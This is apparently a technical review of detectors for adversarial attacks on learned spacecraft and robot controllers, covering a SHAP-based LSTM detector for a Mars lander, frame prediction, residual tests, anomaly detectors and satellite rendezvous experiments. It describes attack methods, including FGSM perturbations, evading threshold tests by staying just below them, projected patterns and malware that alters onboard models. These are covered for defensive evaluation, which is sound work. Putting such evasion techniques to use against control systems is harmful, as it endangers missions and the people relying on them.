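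The 91% is the accuracy on validation data, and the LSTM detector scored 90% in the final test. Hickling and colleagues describe a balanced test, at least for the convolutional detector, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked inputs, so guessing would score 50%. The test course supplied a clean and an attacked version of the input at every step. A balanced test is easier to interpret than one with few attacks, but this one doesn't reproduce a flight in which an attack gradually pushes the drone off course.

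The plain network's SHAP values took 13 seconds to compute, which suggests that it received the pixel values and not the 48 internal ones. If so, the comparison changed both the type of network and its input. The 56% result therefore doesn't rule out plain networks, which might do much better with the 48 internal values.

### One time step through the landing detector

The landing detector applies the same idea to the camera-guided Mars policy. At each time step, DeepSHAP compares the 16 features that the policy extracts from its two camera images with those from 1,000 background states, which Wang and Aouf picked at random from the simulator. It then calculates how much each feature contributed to thrust along each of the three axes, producing a table of 3 rows and 16 columns.

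An LSTM with 64 units processes the table's three rows one at a time. Each row holds the 16 contributions to thrust along one axis. The LSTM's final state passes to further layers, which classify the policy as under attack or not at that time step.

This LSTM processes a sequence of the three thrust directions rather than a sequence of time steps. The drone detector could detect a sudden change over ten time steps. The landing detector keeps nothing from one step to the next, and its only information about the past is the previous camera image, which the policy also receives. It can raise an alarm on the first attacked frame, but it cannot detect a jump in the SHAP values since the previous frame or a drift over ten seconds.

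Wang and Aouf argue that an attack affects all three thrust commands and that an LSTM can learn how the commands depend on one another. This is plausible, but the order of the axes is arbitrary, and a plain network could take all 48 numbers at once. They report no comparison with such a network. The same group's detector for spacecraft rendezvous, described in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (2023), uses a similar table with 9 rows and 1,000 columns.

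It is also unclear whether the detector needs SHAP values. Once the policy's weights and the background samples are fixed, the 16 features determine the 48 SHAP values, so any evidence of an attack in the SHAP values is also in the features. The SHAP values may still present that evidence in a more useful form, because they give more weight to features that affect the thrust.

Wang and Aouf don't report the obvious test, which would be to train the same detector directly on the 16 features. Fidel and colleagues list an earlier detector that used raw internal activations to catch attacks on classifiers. It averaged 87% accuracy when trained and tested on the same attack, and did much worse on other attacks. This slightly favours SHAP values, but the two studies used different measures and attacks.

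Using features instead of pixels also reduces the number of SHAP values to compute for the three commands, from 10,368 for the two camera images to 48. Wang and Aouf say this could make the method fast enough to use in flight, but they give no running times.

### Accuracy on stored examples and in flight

Wang and Aouf built a dataset of 60,000 SHAP tables, half from clean inputs and half from inputs attacked with FGSM. The attacked half contained 6,000 examples at each of the five perturbation sizes, from 1/255 to 20/255. They trained the detector on 80% of the dataset and tested it on the remaining 12,000 examples. Its accuracy was 96.89% on the training examples and 97.16% on the test examples.

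Because the dataset is balanced, a detector that never raises an alarm would get only about half of the examples right. The 97.16% accuracy also means that the false alarm rate is at most about 5.7%, which is what it would be if all of the roughly 341 errors were false alarms on the roughly 6,000 clean test examples. The actual rate is probably lower, since some of the errors are almost certainly missed attacks.

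Wang and Aouf don't say whether they kept all the frames from each descent in the same set when they divided their data for training and testing. Successive frames look much alike, so splitting them at random would put near-copies of training examples in the test set. A detector that partly memorised its training examples could then score better than it would on a new descent.

They next ran the detector during the attacked landings:

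| Perturbation size (ε) | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 84.0% |
| 5/255 | 98.94% |
| 10/255 | 99.39% |
| 15/255 | 99.76% |
| 20/255 | 99.64% |

The detector made very few errors at five grey levels or more but far more at one grey level, so the 96.35% average does not represent any of the five cases well.

### Why the attack window matters

A detector that never fires has an accuracy equal to the share of clean steps. If an attack covers 30 steps of a 160-step descent, that accuracy is 130/160, or 81.25%. The 84.0% accuracy at 1/255 would then be barely better than having no detector.

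The descent length of about 160 steps is an inference from the second of ESA's two experiments, in which a 30-step attack could start as late as step 130. If descents lasted 300 steps, a detector that never reports an attack would score 90%. If the attack instead began at a random step and continued to touchdown, it would cover about half the steps on average, and the same detector would score about 50%.

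ESA's averages suggested that the published figures come from attacks that ran to touchdown, and the stored examples support this. One tenth of those examples were attacked at 1/255, or one grey level. If the test set had the same mix as the whole dataset, the detector caught at least about 72% of the attacks at this level, even if all its test errors fell in that group.

If the flights had 30 attacked steps out of 160, an accuracy of 84.0% would mean about 26 wrong verdicts per descent. Hardly any of these could be false alarms, because the detector made fewer than two errors of any kind per descent at the larger perturbation sizes, and a weaker attack should not make clean steps harder to judge. The detector would therefore have missed about 24 or more of the 30 attacked steps, giving a detection rate of at most about 20%, far below 72%.

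If half the steps were attacked, the same calculation gives a detection rate of 68% to 70%, close to the result on stored examples. The published figures therefore almost certainly come from attacks that ran to touchdown. If so, the comparison with 81.25% doesn't apply to them, and the detector caught roughly two thirds of the attacked frames even at one grey level, a better result than 84.0% alone suggests.

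The detector did well on larger perturbations under either interpretation. At 5/255, for example, it was wrong on 1.06% of steps. With half the steps under attack, it missed at most about 2% of the attacked steps and raised false alarms on at most about 2% of the clean ones. These limits are low for a single time step, but even at a low rate, false alarms accumulate over a whole descent.

### Unfamiliar states after an attack

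The ESA project tested a second detector, based on a Transformer, which compares all parts of its input with one another at once instead of processing them in sequence. The first task used the attack that ran to touchdown, and the second task used the 30-step attack.

| Detector | Stored test examples | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 97.16% | 96.06% | 90.16% |
| Transformer | 96.58% | 97.89% | 92.92% |

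The Transformer was slightly less accurate than the LSTM on stored examples but more accurate in both flight tasks. ESA concludes that the Transformer outperforms the LSTM. This may well be right, but ESA gives only average accuracies, so it isn't clear how much the results varied between descents. Because the ranking changed in flight, accuracy on stored examples may be a poor basis for choosing a detector.

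Both detectors were less accurate in the second task, where their accuracy can be compared with that of a detector that never fires. With 160 steps per descent, such a detector would score 81.25%, only about nine points below the LSTM's 90.16%. The LSTM misclassified about 16 steps per descent. If all of these were missed attacks, it detected only 48% of attacked steps; if all were false alarms, it flagged 12% of clean steps. The Transformer's corresponding limits are a 62% detection rate and a false alarm rate of about 9%.

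False alarms are the more likely explanation for much of the loss. An attack can leave the lander in a position or at a speed that it never reaches in normal descents. After the attack stops, the camera images are genuine again, but the features and SHAP values may still differ from anything in the clean training data. ESA similarly describes the difficulty as telling an attack apart from an anomaly that was absent from the detector's training data.

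Such an alarm might be useful after an attack, because the lander is off course, but a strong gust or a weak engine could put it in the same state. A detector that can't distinguish these causes from an attack would report an attack during an ordinary fault, when the policy most depends on accurate information about what is wrong.

### The same attack in training and testing

Every attacked example, in training and in the flight tests, came from FGSM with the same five values of ε, so the high accuracy shows only that the detector recognises the kind of attack it was trained on. It wasn't tested on BIM, a perturbation of three grey levels, or a change confined to a few pixels. Fidel and colleagues tested their classifier detector on unfamiliar attacks with good results, which gives some reason for optimism. This is weak evidence about a lander, though, because their classifier sorted photographs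 into ten possible labels, while a lander's controller sets continuous thrust.

The clean examples are similarly limited because they came from a simulator that renders the same terrain model, and Wang and Aouf describe no tests with dust on the lens, camera noise or a different landing site. The detector might have learned to recognise adversarial perturbations, or it might flag any image that differs from a clean rendering. Testing it on images with random changes of five grey levels would help to show which. If it flagged those images as often as FGSM attacks, its false alarm rate with a real camera could be very high. ESA did not test the landing detector on real images, citing the difficulty of simulating the Mars site.

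The attacker also did not try to evade the detector, since FGSM perturbations are computed without regard to the SHAP values. A white-box attacker could search for a perturbation that changes the thrust while keeping the SHAP values close to normal. This may be harder than fooling the policy alone, because the SHAP values have to add up to the command, so a large change in thrust must change some of them. But a command that is wrong for the current position may be normal at another point in the descent, and its SHAP values may be normal there too. The landing detector checks each time step separately, which would make such a substitution harder to detect.

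Explanations can also help an attacker choose when to strike. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes attacks that first identify the time steps that matter most to an agent's success. Attacking 10% of the steps could substantially reduce the agent's reward, and more faithful explanations made the attacks more effective. These results come from other learned agents, not landers. Keeping the SHAP values secret would offer little protection, since an attacker with the policy's weights could calculate similar ones.

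The same survey also describes a defensive method called SHINE, which uses explanations to find the features that activate a backdoor in a trained policy, then retrains the policy to weaken those features' effect. Cheng and colleagues present this as a reason not to abandon explanations, and that seems right.

### Attacks too small to prevent a landing

Wang and Aouf have a reasonable reply to concerns about the 84.0%. The attacks that were hardest to detect were also harmless, since the lander succeeded in all 30 descents at 1/255. A perturbation that barely alters the features will barely alter the thrust or the SHAP values, so harmless attacks would also be hard to detect. Similarly, Hickling and colleagues found that only about 61% of their attacks on the drone changed the turning command by at least a third of its range, and they suspect that the others were hard to detect because they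 changed so little.

This reply works best for a single frame. An attacker who planned the whole descent, which FGSM does not do, might find small changes that are each hard to detect but together make the lander miss its target by a large distance. Wang and Aouf also did not test perturbations of two or three grey levels, which could cause some failed landings and still escape detection on many frames.

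The accuracy figures also don't show how soon the first alarm comes. In an 80-frame attack, a detector that misses the first 20 frames has the same detection rate as one that misses 20 scattered frames, but it may raise the alarm too late for another controller to save the landing.

Hickling and colleagues' program stops the drone when the detector reports an attack. A lander halfway through its descent cannot stop and wait. Wang and Aouf, like ESA, leave the question of how to respond to an alarm for future work. Even when the alarm is correct, handing control to a less precise fallback controller could do more harm than ignoring the alarm at an attack strength of 1/255.

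## Other detection methods, tested on games, robots and control systems

Wang and Aouf trained their SHAP-based detector on thousands of examples of the attack it had to detect. Most other detectors for learned controllers don't need examples of attacks. They learn or calculate what normally happens next, and raise an alarm when something different happens. Researchers have tested them on video games, simulated robots and standard control problems, often against faults rather than deliberate attacks, so the results only partly apply to landing.

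### Predicting the next camera frame

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, used a network to predict the current frame an agent should receive, based on the previous few frames and the actions it took. The policy runs on both the real frame and the predicted one, and each run gives a probability for every available action. The detector adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

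Suppose the agent assigns "up", "down" and "stay" probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 when given the predicted frame, but 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 when given the real one. The differences are 0.7, 0.7 and 0, a total of 1.4 out of a possible 2, which strongly suggests an attack. Comparing actions works better here than comparing pixels would, because a faint perturbation would be hard to tell from ordinary prediction errors in the pixels but stands out if it changes the action.

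The attacker may have perturbed the earlier frames too. Lin and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the perturbations were designed to fool the policy, not the prediction network. In their tests, the difference between the two sets of probabilities stayed high through attacks lasting 200 consecutive frames.

Lin and colleagues tested the detector on five Atari games against FGSM, its iterative version BIM and a stronger, optimisation-based attack. The perturbation size was 0.003, less than one grey level. The detector compared favourably with three others borrowed from image classification. A later survey gives its accuracy as 60% to 100%, but Lin and colleagues publish no accuracy figures. They plot precision, the share of alarms that are correct, against the detection rate, and they count only attacks that changed the agent's action.

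Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are, and in these tests half of all time steps were under attack. For a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, about 95% of alarms would be correct under those conditions. If only 1% of steps were under attack, that would fall to about 15%.

The method also gives the agent a way to respond to an alarm, a problem Wang and Aouf left for future work. The agent can act on the predicted frame instead of the one it received. In the Atari tests, it kept much of its score this way even when a large share of the frames were attacked. A lander could do the same for a while without handing over to a fallback controller.

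Good enough predictions are hard to get. Lin and colleagues trained their prediction network on a million frames per game, and found in Pong that more accurate predictions gave better detection. They expect the method to suit controlled settings better than the open physical world. A lander sees its landing site only once, although engineers could perhaps render the expected view from a stored terrain map. Successive images from high altitude also look nearly identical at 24 by 24 pixels, so a prediction network might learn to copy the previous frame, including any perturbation in it. The policy would then choose the same wrong thrust for the predicted and actual frames, and the detector would miss the attack.

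The attacker in these tests did not know about the detector, which is a serious limitation. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) cites work in which attackers defeated detectors for image classifiers by tailoring their perturbations to them. Lin and colleagues argue, but did not test, that such an attacker would have to start several frames early to fool the prediction network as well, which would give the detector more chances to catch the attack.

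### Noticing when rewards fall short

An attack that does harm must eventually lower the agent's reward. Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, used this as the warning sign. Their agent has two sub-policies, one for normal conditions and one for attacks, and a "master" network that chooses between them. The master's only input is the advantage of each sub-policy, a measure of how much better or worse things went than expected. In its simplest form,

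advantage = reward + γ · V(next state) − V(current state)

where V is the total future reward that the agent expects from a state and γ discounts later rewards. If the agent expected 50 points, received 1 and now expects 40, then with γ = 0.99 the advantage is 1 + 39.6 − 50 = −9.4. One such result may be bad luck, but a run of them suggests that the observations are wrong.

The design's main attraction is that it needs no assumptions about how the attacker computes the perturbations, but the experiments tested only attacks that added random errors or a bias to the state, without using the policy's gradient. In the main comparison, the experimenters also told the master when an attack was under way, so they did not test whether it could detect one. After training with intermittent attacks, the agent with two sub-policies earned 99% of the normal reward in attack-free tests, while an ordinary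 PPO agent earned 47%. This shows that separate sub-policies can stop attacks from spoiling what an agent learns.

In a separate test, the master had to infer when attacks were happening while the agent balanced a simulated pole. After some initial learning, its choices matched the attack periods with few exceptions, but Havens and colleagues give no detection or false alarm rate. They also acknowledge that the agent must receive a poor reward before it can react.

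This method would be hard to use on a lander. The lander's policy no longer learns during flight, so engineers would have to train both sub-policies beforehand. The method also needs a reliable reward. A simulator provides the lander's exact position and speed, but a real lander would have to calculate the reward from its sensor readings, and an attacker who falsified those readings would falsify the reward too.

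*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related detector based on deviations from the Bellman equation, which links the value of one state to the reward and the value of the next. Under certain conditions, it detects an attack and avoids false alarms with high probability, even if the attack starts late or is intermittent. These guarantees are asymptotic, and a one-minute descent with 300 decisions may be far too short for them to be useful.

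### Testing residuals

A navigation filter already calculates residuals, so a lander that has one can test them with almost no extra computation. Suppose the filter predicts an altitude of 380 metres and the altimeter reads 372 metres. The residual is −8 metres. If the residual normally has a standard deviation of 2 metres, this is −4 standard deviations, and its square is 16. If normal residuals follow a bell curve, the square exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time. With 6.63 as the threshold, the test raises an alarm.

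With more than one sensor, engineers combine the residuals into a single squared distance that accounts for correlations between them. The threshold rises with the number of sensors, to 9.21 for two at the same 1% false alarm rate. At that rate, about 19 in 20 unattacked 300-step descents would have at least one false alarm.

A patient attacker can stay below the threshold. If the attacker shifts every residual by half a standard deviation, or 1 metre, the test flags about 2% of steps instead of 1%. No single step reveals the attack, but the small errors all point the same way, so adding them up does. A cumulative sum test uses

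Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.25)

where zₜ is the residual in standard deviations and 0.25 is an allowance for noise. The test raises an alarm when S passes 5. Without an attack, z averages zero and the allowance keeps pulling the sum back down. With the attack, z averages 0.5, so the sum grows by about 0.25 per step and reaches 5 after about 20 steps. At five decisions a second, that takes four seconds.

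These settings would cause too many false alarms in flight. By a standard approximation, the sum passes 5 about once every 140 steps when nothing is wrong, or about twice per descent. Raising the threshold to 11 would cut this to roughly one false alarm every twelve descents, but the test would then need about 40 steps, or eight seconds, to detect the same attack. The test also detects only readings that are too high, and adding a second sum for low readings would double the false alarms.

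The filter corrects its estimate towards the false reading, so if the altimeter is the only source of altitude, a fixed error soon vanishes from the residual. To keep the residual at 1 metre, the attacker has to move the false altitude steadily away from the true one. If the filter corrects its estimate by a fifth of each residual, the estimate drifts by 0.2 metres per step, and the error reaches about 4 metres after 20 steps and 8 metres after 40. The alarm may therefore come only after the attack has done significant damage, especially near the ground.

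A disturbance attack also produces residuals, since the lander no longer moves as the filter predicts. Distinguishing an unexpected push from a false reading requires a second, independent sensor. Wang and Aouf's camera-only policy has no navigation estimate to test, so engineers would have to add a filter and probably an altimeter or inertial sensor.

### Learning what normal motion looks like

A residual test needs a mathematical model of the vehicle, but a network can instead learn from normal runs how each action usually changes the state. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on the lunar-lander game mentioned earlier, a two-dimensional simulation with an eight-number state and four possible actions. The tests included nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors and a stuck engine, but no deliberate attacks.

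Each detector's AUC measures how well it separates steps after the fault from clean ones. The best detector, PEDM, averaged 0.874. It uses several networks that each predict a range of possible next states, and its anomaly score is the distance from the actual next state to the nearest prediction. A detector that summarises recent observations with simple statistics averaged 0.839. One that measures how far the current state lies from the average normal state reached only 0.649.

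The cumulative sum detector averaged 0.495, no better than guessing. This doesn't contradict the example above. In a later paper, the same researchers say their version adds up how far each part of the state lies from its average in normal runs. A lander's altitude moves away from its average in every descent, even when nothing is wrong. A cumulative sum of residuals from a good motion model doesn't have this problem.

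Added noise, missing values and shuffled readings were easy to detect, with the best detector reaching an AUC of at least 0.998. The best AUC was only 0.697 when observations arrived up to ten steps late, because each late observation is genuine. An attacker who replayed recent camera frames might be equally hard to detect. The best detector also took an average of about 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of the 334 remaining after the fault began, counting missed faults as detected at the end of the run.

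*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) extended the comparison to fifteen detectors and six simulated tasks, including walking robots and a simple video game. The paper's new detector, ACTI, uses one network to predict each change of state forwards and another to predict it backwards. It compares how well the two predictions fit, checks whether the result is unusual for that moment in a normal run, and averages over the last 20 steps.

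ACTI had the highest average AUC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. It took 1.7 microseconds per step, while PEDM took 222. ACTI's false alarm rate was 12.8% at a threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps. That would mean about 38 false alarms in a 300-step descent, far too many if the first one triggers a handover to a fallback controller.

Mittag and colleagues also tested a version without the backward network. Its AUC and false alarm rate were statistically similar to those of the full version, and it raised alarms sooner, so they recommend the simpler version. The largest gain came from averaging over 20 steps. Including the agent's action helped only slightly, raising the AUC by 0.010 and bringing the alarm forward by 6 steps.

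Their evaluation method may matter more for landing than the detector does. A detector's score often drifts upwards during a run even when nothing is wrong, so comparing late, faulty steps with early, clean ones can make the detector look better than it is. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, one detector had an AUC of 0.90 by this comparison but only 0.54 when each faulty step was compared with the same moment in a fault-free run. In the later study, eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to find a fault in runs that had none.

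Wang and Aouf's flight tests may have the same weakness. Their attacks probably ran from a random moment until touchdown, so most steps near the ground were under attack and most steps high up were not. A detector would therefore have gained accuracy by partly learning to recognise low altitude. They could check whether this happened by running the detector on unattacked descents and counting alarms at each altitude.

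*DEEDEE* (2025) describes a detector that uses two time-series statistics, where an earlier detector used hundreds, and needs much less computation. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) sets the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses stored examples to bound how often future decisions will be wrong. The paper claims a guaranteed detection rate and up to 17% better detection than earlier methods. Such guarantees normally require the stored examples to resemble later data, which an attacker has an incentive to prevent.

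*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, by Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, describes several detectors for deliberate attacks. One, by Korkmaz and colleagues, measures how sharply the policy's cost function curves around an observation, because the curvature differs between clean and attacked inputs. Majadas and colleagues group normal state changes into clusters and flag any change that falls outside them. Garcia and colleagues use a memory of past safe states to detect attacks and to help correct suspicious observations.

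The same survey recommends that studies report false alarms, missed attacks, the delay before an alarm, how well the system recovers, and performance against attackers who adapt to the detector. None of the experiments above reports all of these. Mittag and colleagues report false alarms and delays but test no attacks, whereas Lin and colleagues test attacks and recovery but report no delays. Demontis and colleagues found no defence for learned driving that had been tested on a real vehicle.

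### Checking the thrust command

A detector can also check whether the command itself looks reasonable, instead of checking the observations. One approach measures the policy's uncertainty. Lin and colleagues' comparison included a detector that runs the policy 30 times on the same frame, each time switching off a random 20% of the units in one part of the network, and checks how much the results vary. It did worse than frame prediction on the Atari games.

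The extra computation might be feasible on a lander. The policy that Gaudet and colleagues trained needs less than a millisecond per decision, so 30 runs would fit into a 0.2-second time step. A larger problem is that an attack can produce a wrong command that hardly varies between runs.

Limits on thrust and its rate of change are simpler. If a normal descent never changed an engine's thrust by more than 500 newtons in one step, a jump of 2,000 newtons would be suspicious. But an attacker could make the same change over four steps without breaking the limit. Normal descents may also contain jumps, for instance when Wang and Aouf's lander switches from one policy to the next.

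A command can pass all of these checks and still be wrong, because the right thrust depends on where the lander really is. Suppose a lander is 100 metres above Mars and descending at 20 m/s. To stop exactly at the ground with constant braking, it must slow down by

v² / 2h = 400 / 200 = 2 m/s²

If an attack makes the altitude appear to be 150 metres, the same formula gives only 1.33 m/s². That command would be correct at 150 metres, it is smooth and well within the engines' limits, and the policy's output may show no uncertainty. But if the 50-metre error persists, the lander hits the ground at about 11.5 m/s.

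Comparing the policy's command with that of a classical guidance law is useful only if the guidance law gets its position and velocity from sensors the attacker hasn't touched. If both use the same false altitude, both will produce the same wrong command. Even with independent sensors, the alarm threshold has to be loose, because a learned policy may differ from a simple guidance law for good reasons. To choose the threshold, engineers would need to measure how much the two commands normally differ over many simulated descents.

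*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) raises the same issue for learned controllers in mobile-phone networks. Safety arguments for switching to a fallback controller usually depend on the monitor's information being either perfect or randomly wrong. An engineer can estimate how often random errors will make the monitor fail, but an attacker who controls its inputs can choose errors that make it fail whenever it matters. This is a strong reason to give a lander's detector at least one sensor that the policy doesn't use.

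### Which method suits which attack

The entries below that name a game or task rest on experiments. The others are inferences from how each method works.

| Method | Perturbed images | Sensor bias | Disturbance attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame prediction | Worked on five Atari games | Only if it also predicts that sensor's readings | Probably misses slow pushes |
| Sub-policies chosen by advantage | Late, and only with a trusted reward | Worked on a simulated pole, with a trusted reward | Late, and only with a trusted reward |
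| Single-step residual test | Only if the images feed a position estimate | Catches large, sudden errors | Catches strong, sudden pushes |
| Cumulative sum of residuals | Only if the images feed a position estimate | Catches small, lasting errors after a delay | Catches lasting pushes after a delay |
| Learned model of normal motion | Caught faults in a simple video game; untested against attacks | Caught shifted readings in six simulated tasks | Caught stuck actuators in six simulated tasks |
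| Policy uncertainty | Weaker than frame prediction on Atari games | Misses plausible false values | Only if the lander reaches unfamiliar states |
| Limits on thrust and its rate of change | Only if the command jumps | Only if the command jumps | Misses most, since the command is usually normal |
| Comparison with classical guidance | Useful if guidance uses other sensors | Useful if guidance uses other sensors | Misses most, since both commands respond to the real motion |

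## Tests with real cameras and flight software

The ESA project did not test its Mars landing detector on real data, so the evidence from outside simulation comes from other tasks. The closest evidence is from the project's work on orbital rendezvous, in which one spacecraft uses a camera to approach another. That work used the same kinds of attack and detector as the landing study, and its tests included a real camera.

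### Attacks on a simulated rendezvous

*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, by Wang, Aouf, Pizarro and Honvault, describes a network that estimates a satellite's position and attitude from a single image. The network is more like a lander's navigation software than the lander's policy. Wang and colleagues trained and tested it on 32,500 rendered images of the Jason-1 satellite at distances of 10 to 60 metres. On unattacked test images, its average errors were 0.49 metres in position and 0.68 degrees in attitude.

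FGSM increased these errors, and larger perturbations did more harm. To see whether the errors would spoil an approach, Wang and colleagues added a simple guidance rule that moved the camera towards a point 10 metres from the satellite. They attacked 5, 10, 15 or 20 consecutive frames, starting at six different distances, which makes 24 attacks for each perturbation size:

| Perturbation size (ε) | In grey levels | Attacks that caused a miss |
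|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 128 | 13 of 24 |
| 0.3 | about 77 | 13 of 24 |
| 0.1 | about 26 | 2 of 24 |
| 0.05 | about 13 | 10 of 24 |
| 0.01 | about 3 | 0 of 24 |

Long, late attacks did the most damage. Of the 15 attacks that lasted 20 frames and began within 30 metres, 10 caused a miss. A late attack leaves less room to correct the error, and presumably an attack on a lander close to the ground would too.

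The result for 0.1 looks wrong, since a perturbation half that size caused five times as many misses. Wang and colleagues may have swapped the labels of two tables, because exchanging these rows would give a steady decline. Chance could also explain the result if they ran each combination only once. Their printed guidance formula also calculates the spacecraft's next position from its estimated position instead of its true one. If the simulator did this too, a 5-metre error in the estimate would instantly move the spacecraft 5 metres, and the attacks would look more harmful than they are.

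### The same attacks on laboratory images

For the test with a real camera, Wang and colleagues built a one-ninth-scale model of Jason-1. A robot arm moved the camera towards the model while a motion-capture system recorded the true positions of both. This produced three sequences of 750 images, representing distances from about 51 to 17 metres. Wang and colleagues retrained the pose network and the detector on renderings of the model, so neither had trained on real images. ESA reports an average position error of 1.43 metres on the real images without an attack.

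The attacks were still digital, meaning that a program altered the images after the camera had taken them. The detector again applied an LSTM to SHAP values. Its accuracy was as follows, with the synthetic column averaging three simulated approaches:

| Perturbation size (ε) | Synthetic images | Laboratory images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.97% | 100% |
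| 0.05 | 99.99% | 98.44% |
| 0.01 | 97.67% | 90.44% |

Wang and colleagues report averages of 99.21% for synthetic images and 96.29% for laboratory images. These figures match the averages for only the three smallest perturbation sizes. Averaging all five sizes gives 99.52% and 97.78%. Leaving out the two largest is reasonable, since a change of 77 grey levels is easy to notice, but they don't mention doing so.

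The attacks on the Mars lander ranged from 1 to 20 grey levels, so only the perturbations in the last two rows are comparable in size. In both rows, the detector did worse on real images than on rendered ones, and the gap was widest for the smallest perturbation.

The 100% scores are encouraging because the detector raised no false alarms on clean images in those runs, although it had never trained on a real photograph. It did not mistake ordinary camera noise for an attack. However, the test was fairly easy because the clean images were very similar to one another. Wang and colleagues replaced the background of every image with black, and the camera moved less than a millimetre between frames.

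The lack of false alarms also suggests that nearly all the errors at 0.01 were missed attacks. Each attack lasted ten frames and began with a probability of 0.2. If that probability applied to every clean frame, about 70% of all frames were under attack, and the detector missed roughly 13% of the attacked frames.

Wang and colleagues found that perturbations below 0.05 affected the position estimate more on laboratory images than on synthetic ones. Attacks of this size never caused a miss in the simulated approaches, and the attacks hardest to detect were also harmless in the landing simulations. But Wang and colleagues did not use the laboratory estimates to steer an approach, so it is unclear whether such an attack would cause a miss with a real camera.

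### Projecting the attack onto the satellite

ESA's summary also reports a physical attack, which the journal paper leaves for future work. The team used a projector to cast the calculated perturbation onto the target, so the camera photographed an altered scene. The detector's average "correct detection rate" fell to 80%. ESA suggests the drop might be explained by the lighting, the direction of the light, and the resizing and normalisation done by the camera's firmware.

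These explanations are plausible. FGSM darkens some pixels, but a projector can only add light. If the camera shrinks the image by averaging neighbouring pixels, a rise of five grey levels in one pixel cancels a fall of five in the next. Normalisation then rescales the brightness values. The perturbation that reaches the network may therefore look quite different from those in the detector's training data.

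The same distortions may also have weakened the attack. ESA doesn't say how strong the projected pattern was, how much it increased the network's errors, or how many images the team used. Missing 20% of attacks would be serious if they still worked, but much less so if the camera had already made them harmless. If "correct detection rate" means accuracy and 70% of frames were again under attack, a program that always raised an alarm would score 70%, not far below the detector's 80%.

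### Getting into the flight software

Nobody is likely to aim a projector at the ground below a Mars lander, so an attacker would probably have to reach the camera data through software. Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, distinguish between AI that makes predictions and AI that generates data, then classify the threats by six properties of the spacecraft:

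| Property | How it affects the threat |
|---|---|
| Mission | During a landing, misleading navigation matters more than stealing data |
| Computing and power limits | Simplified models may be easier to fool, and needless computation can drain power |
| Training | A breach of ground systems can expose models trained there; training in space allows poisoned updates |
| Storage | Attackers can alter large models on rewritable drives |
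| Command access | An intruder can replace or delete a model |
| Exposure of the model | Insiders or suppliers can leak it, and similar models may share weaknesses |

Thummala and colleagues argue that an attacker with command access is unlikely to use subtle perturbations, because changing the model directly is faster and more powerful. This is a strong objection to treating FGSM as the main threat to a lander. On a real spacecraft, an attacker with as much access as the one Wang and Aouf simulated might also be able to falsify the thrust commands. Perturbing the images makes most sense for an attacker who controls the camera data but not the commands, or who wants the crash to look like an accident.

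The paper also describes two attacks in a simulation built on NASA's core Flight System (cFS) and its On-board Artificial Intelligence Research platform (OnAIR). cFS is open-source flight software that NASA has used on missions including the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter. OnAIR lets researchers test AI programs alongside cFS. Thummala and colleagues warn that widely shared software may let one attack work on several spacecraft.

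In the first attack scenario, an intruder had breached ground systems and could overwrite a model on the spacecraft. The model predicted changes in velocity from landing-sensor data recorded on a flight of Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket. Malware changed a training setting and retrained the model, which raised its mean squared error from almost zero to more than 10²⁵. The model did not steer anything, although Thummala and colleagues call the result a total compromise of navigation. Even a simple check for impossible values would catch predictions that wrong.

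In the second attack, malware added random noise to video of the Perseverance rover's landing before a crater classifier received it, and the classifier failed to identify the craters. This shows that a program placed between camera and classifier could disrupt crater identification. But the classifier was a stand-in for the rover's map-matching navigation, and the noise was not an adversarial perturbation, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well a real lander would withstand carefully chosen changes.

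Neither test shows how an intruder would get in. The survey *Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats* (2026) notes that a simulated takeover of a small satellite's camera software has the same gap, although a 2023 security exercise did involve a real satellite. Flight data cannot yet provide the missing evidence on detection either. According to *Temporal and Multimodal Deep Learning for Cyberattack Detection in LEO Satellite Systems* (2026), public spacecraft datasets mainly record operational anomalies, not labelled cyberattacks.

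### Attacks on physical robots

Tests on physical robots give better evidence that attacks on learned controllers can work outside simulation. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) believed that *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* reported the first such test on a controller trained by reinforcement learning. They trained a small Anki Vector robot, which could go forward, turn left or turn right, to drive around a walled playground without hitting anything. Then they put a printed pattern, designed to make it choose a bad action, in the robot's view.

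With the pattern directly in front of the robot, the white-box attack succeeded 55% of the time across 50 viewing angles. A black-box attack, which only queried the policy, succeeded 50% of the time. In four other positions, the rates ranged from 29% to 48%. Pan and colleagues varied the brightness, contrast and rotation while designing the pattern so that it would still work when printed and imperfectly placed. They report no test with an ordinary printed picture, which might also have confused the robot sometimes.

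Their simulated driving tests help show whether random noise would harm a landing policy as much as FGSM does, which Wang and Aouf did not test. The driving policy scored 571 without an attack, about 580 to 600 with random noise of up to 13 grey levels, and 6 under FGSM with the same limit. This makes it more likely that the Mars landings failed because the attacker chose the changes carefully, although a driving policy may handle noise better than a landing policy.

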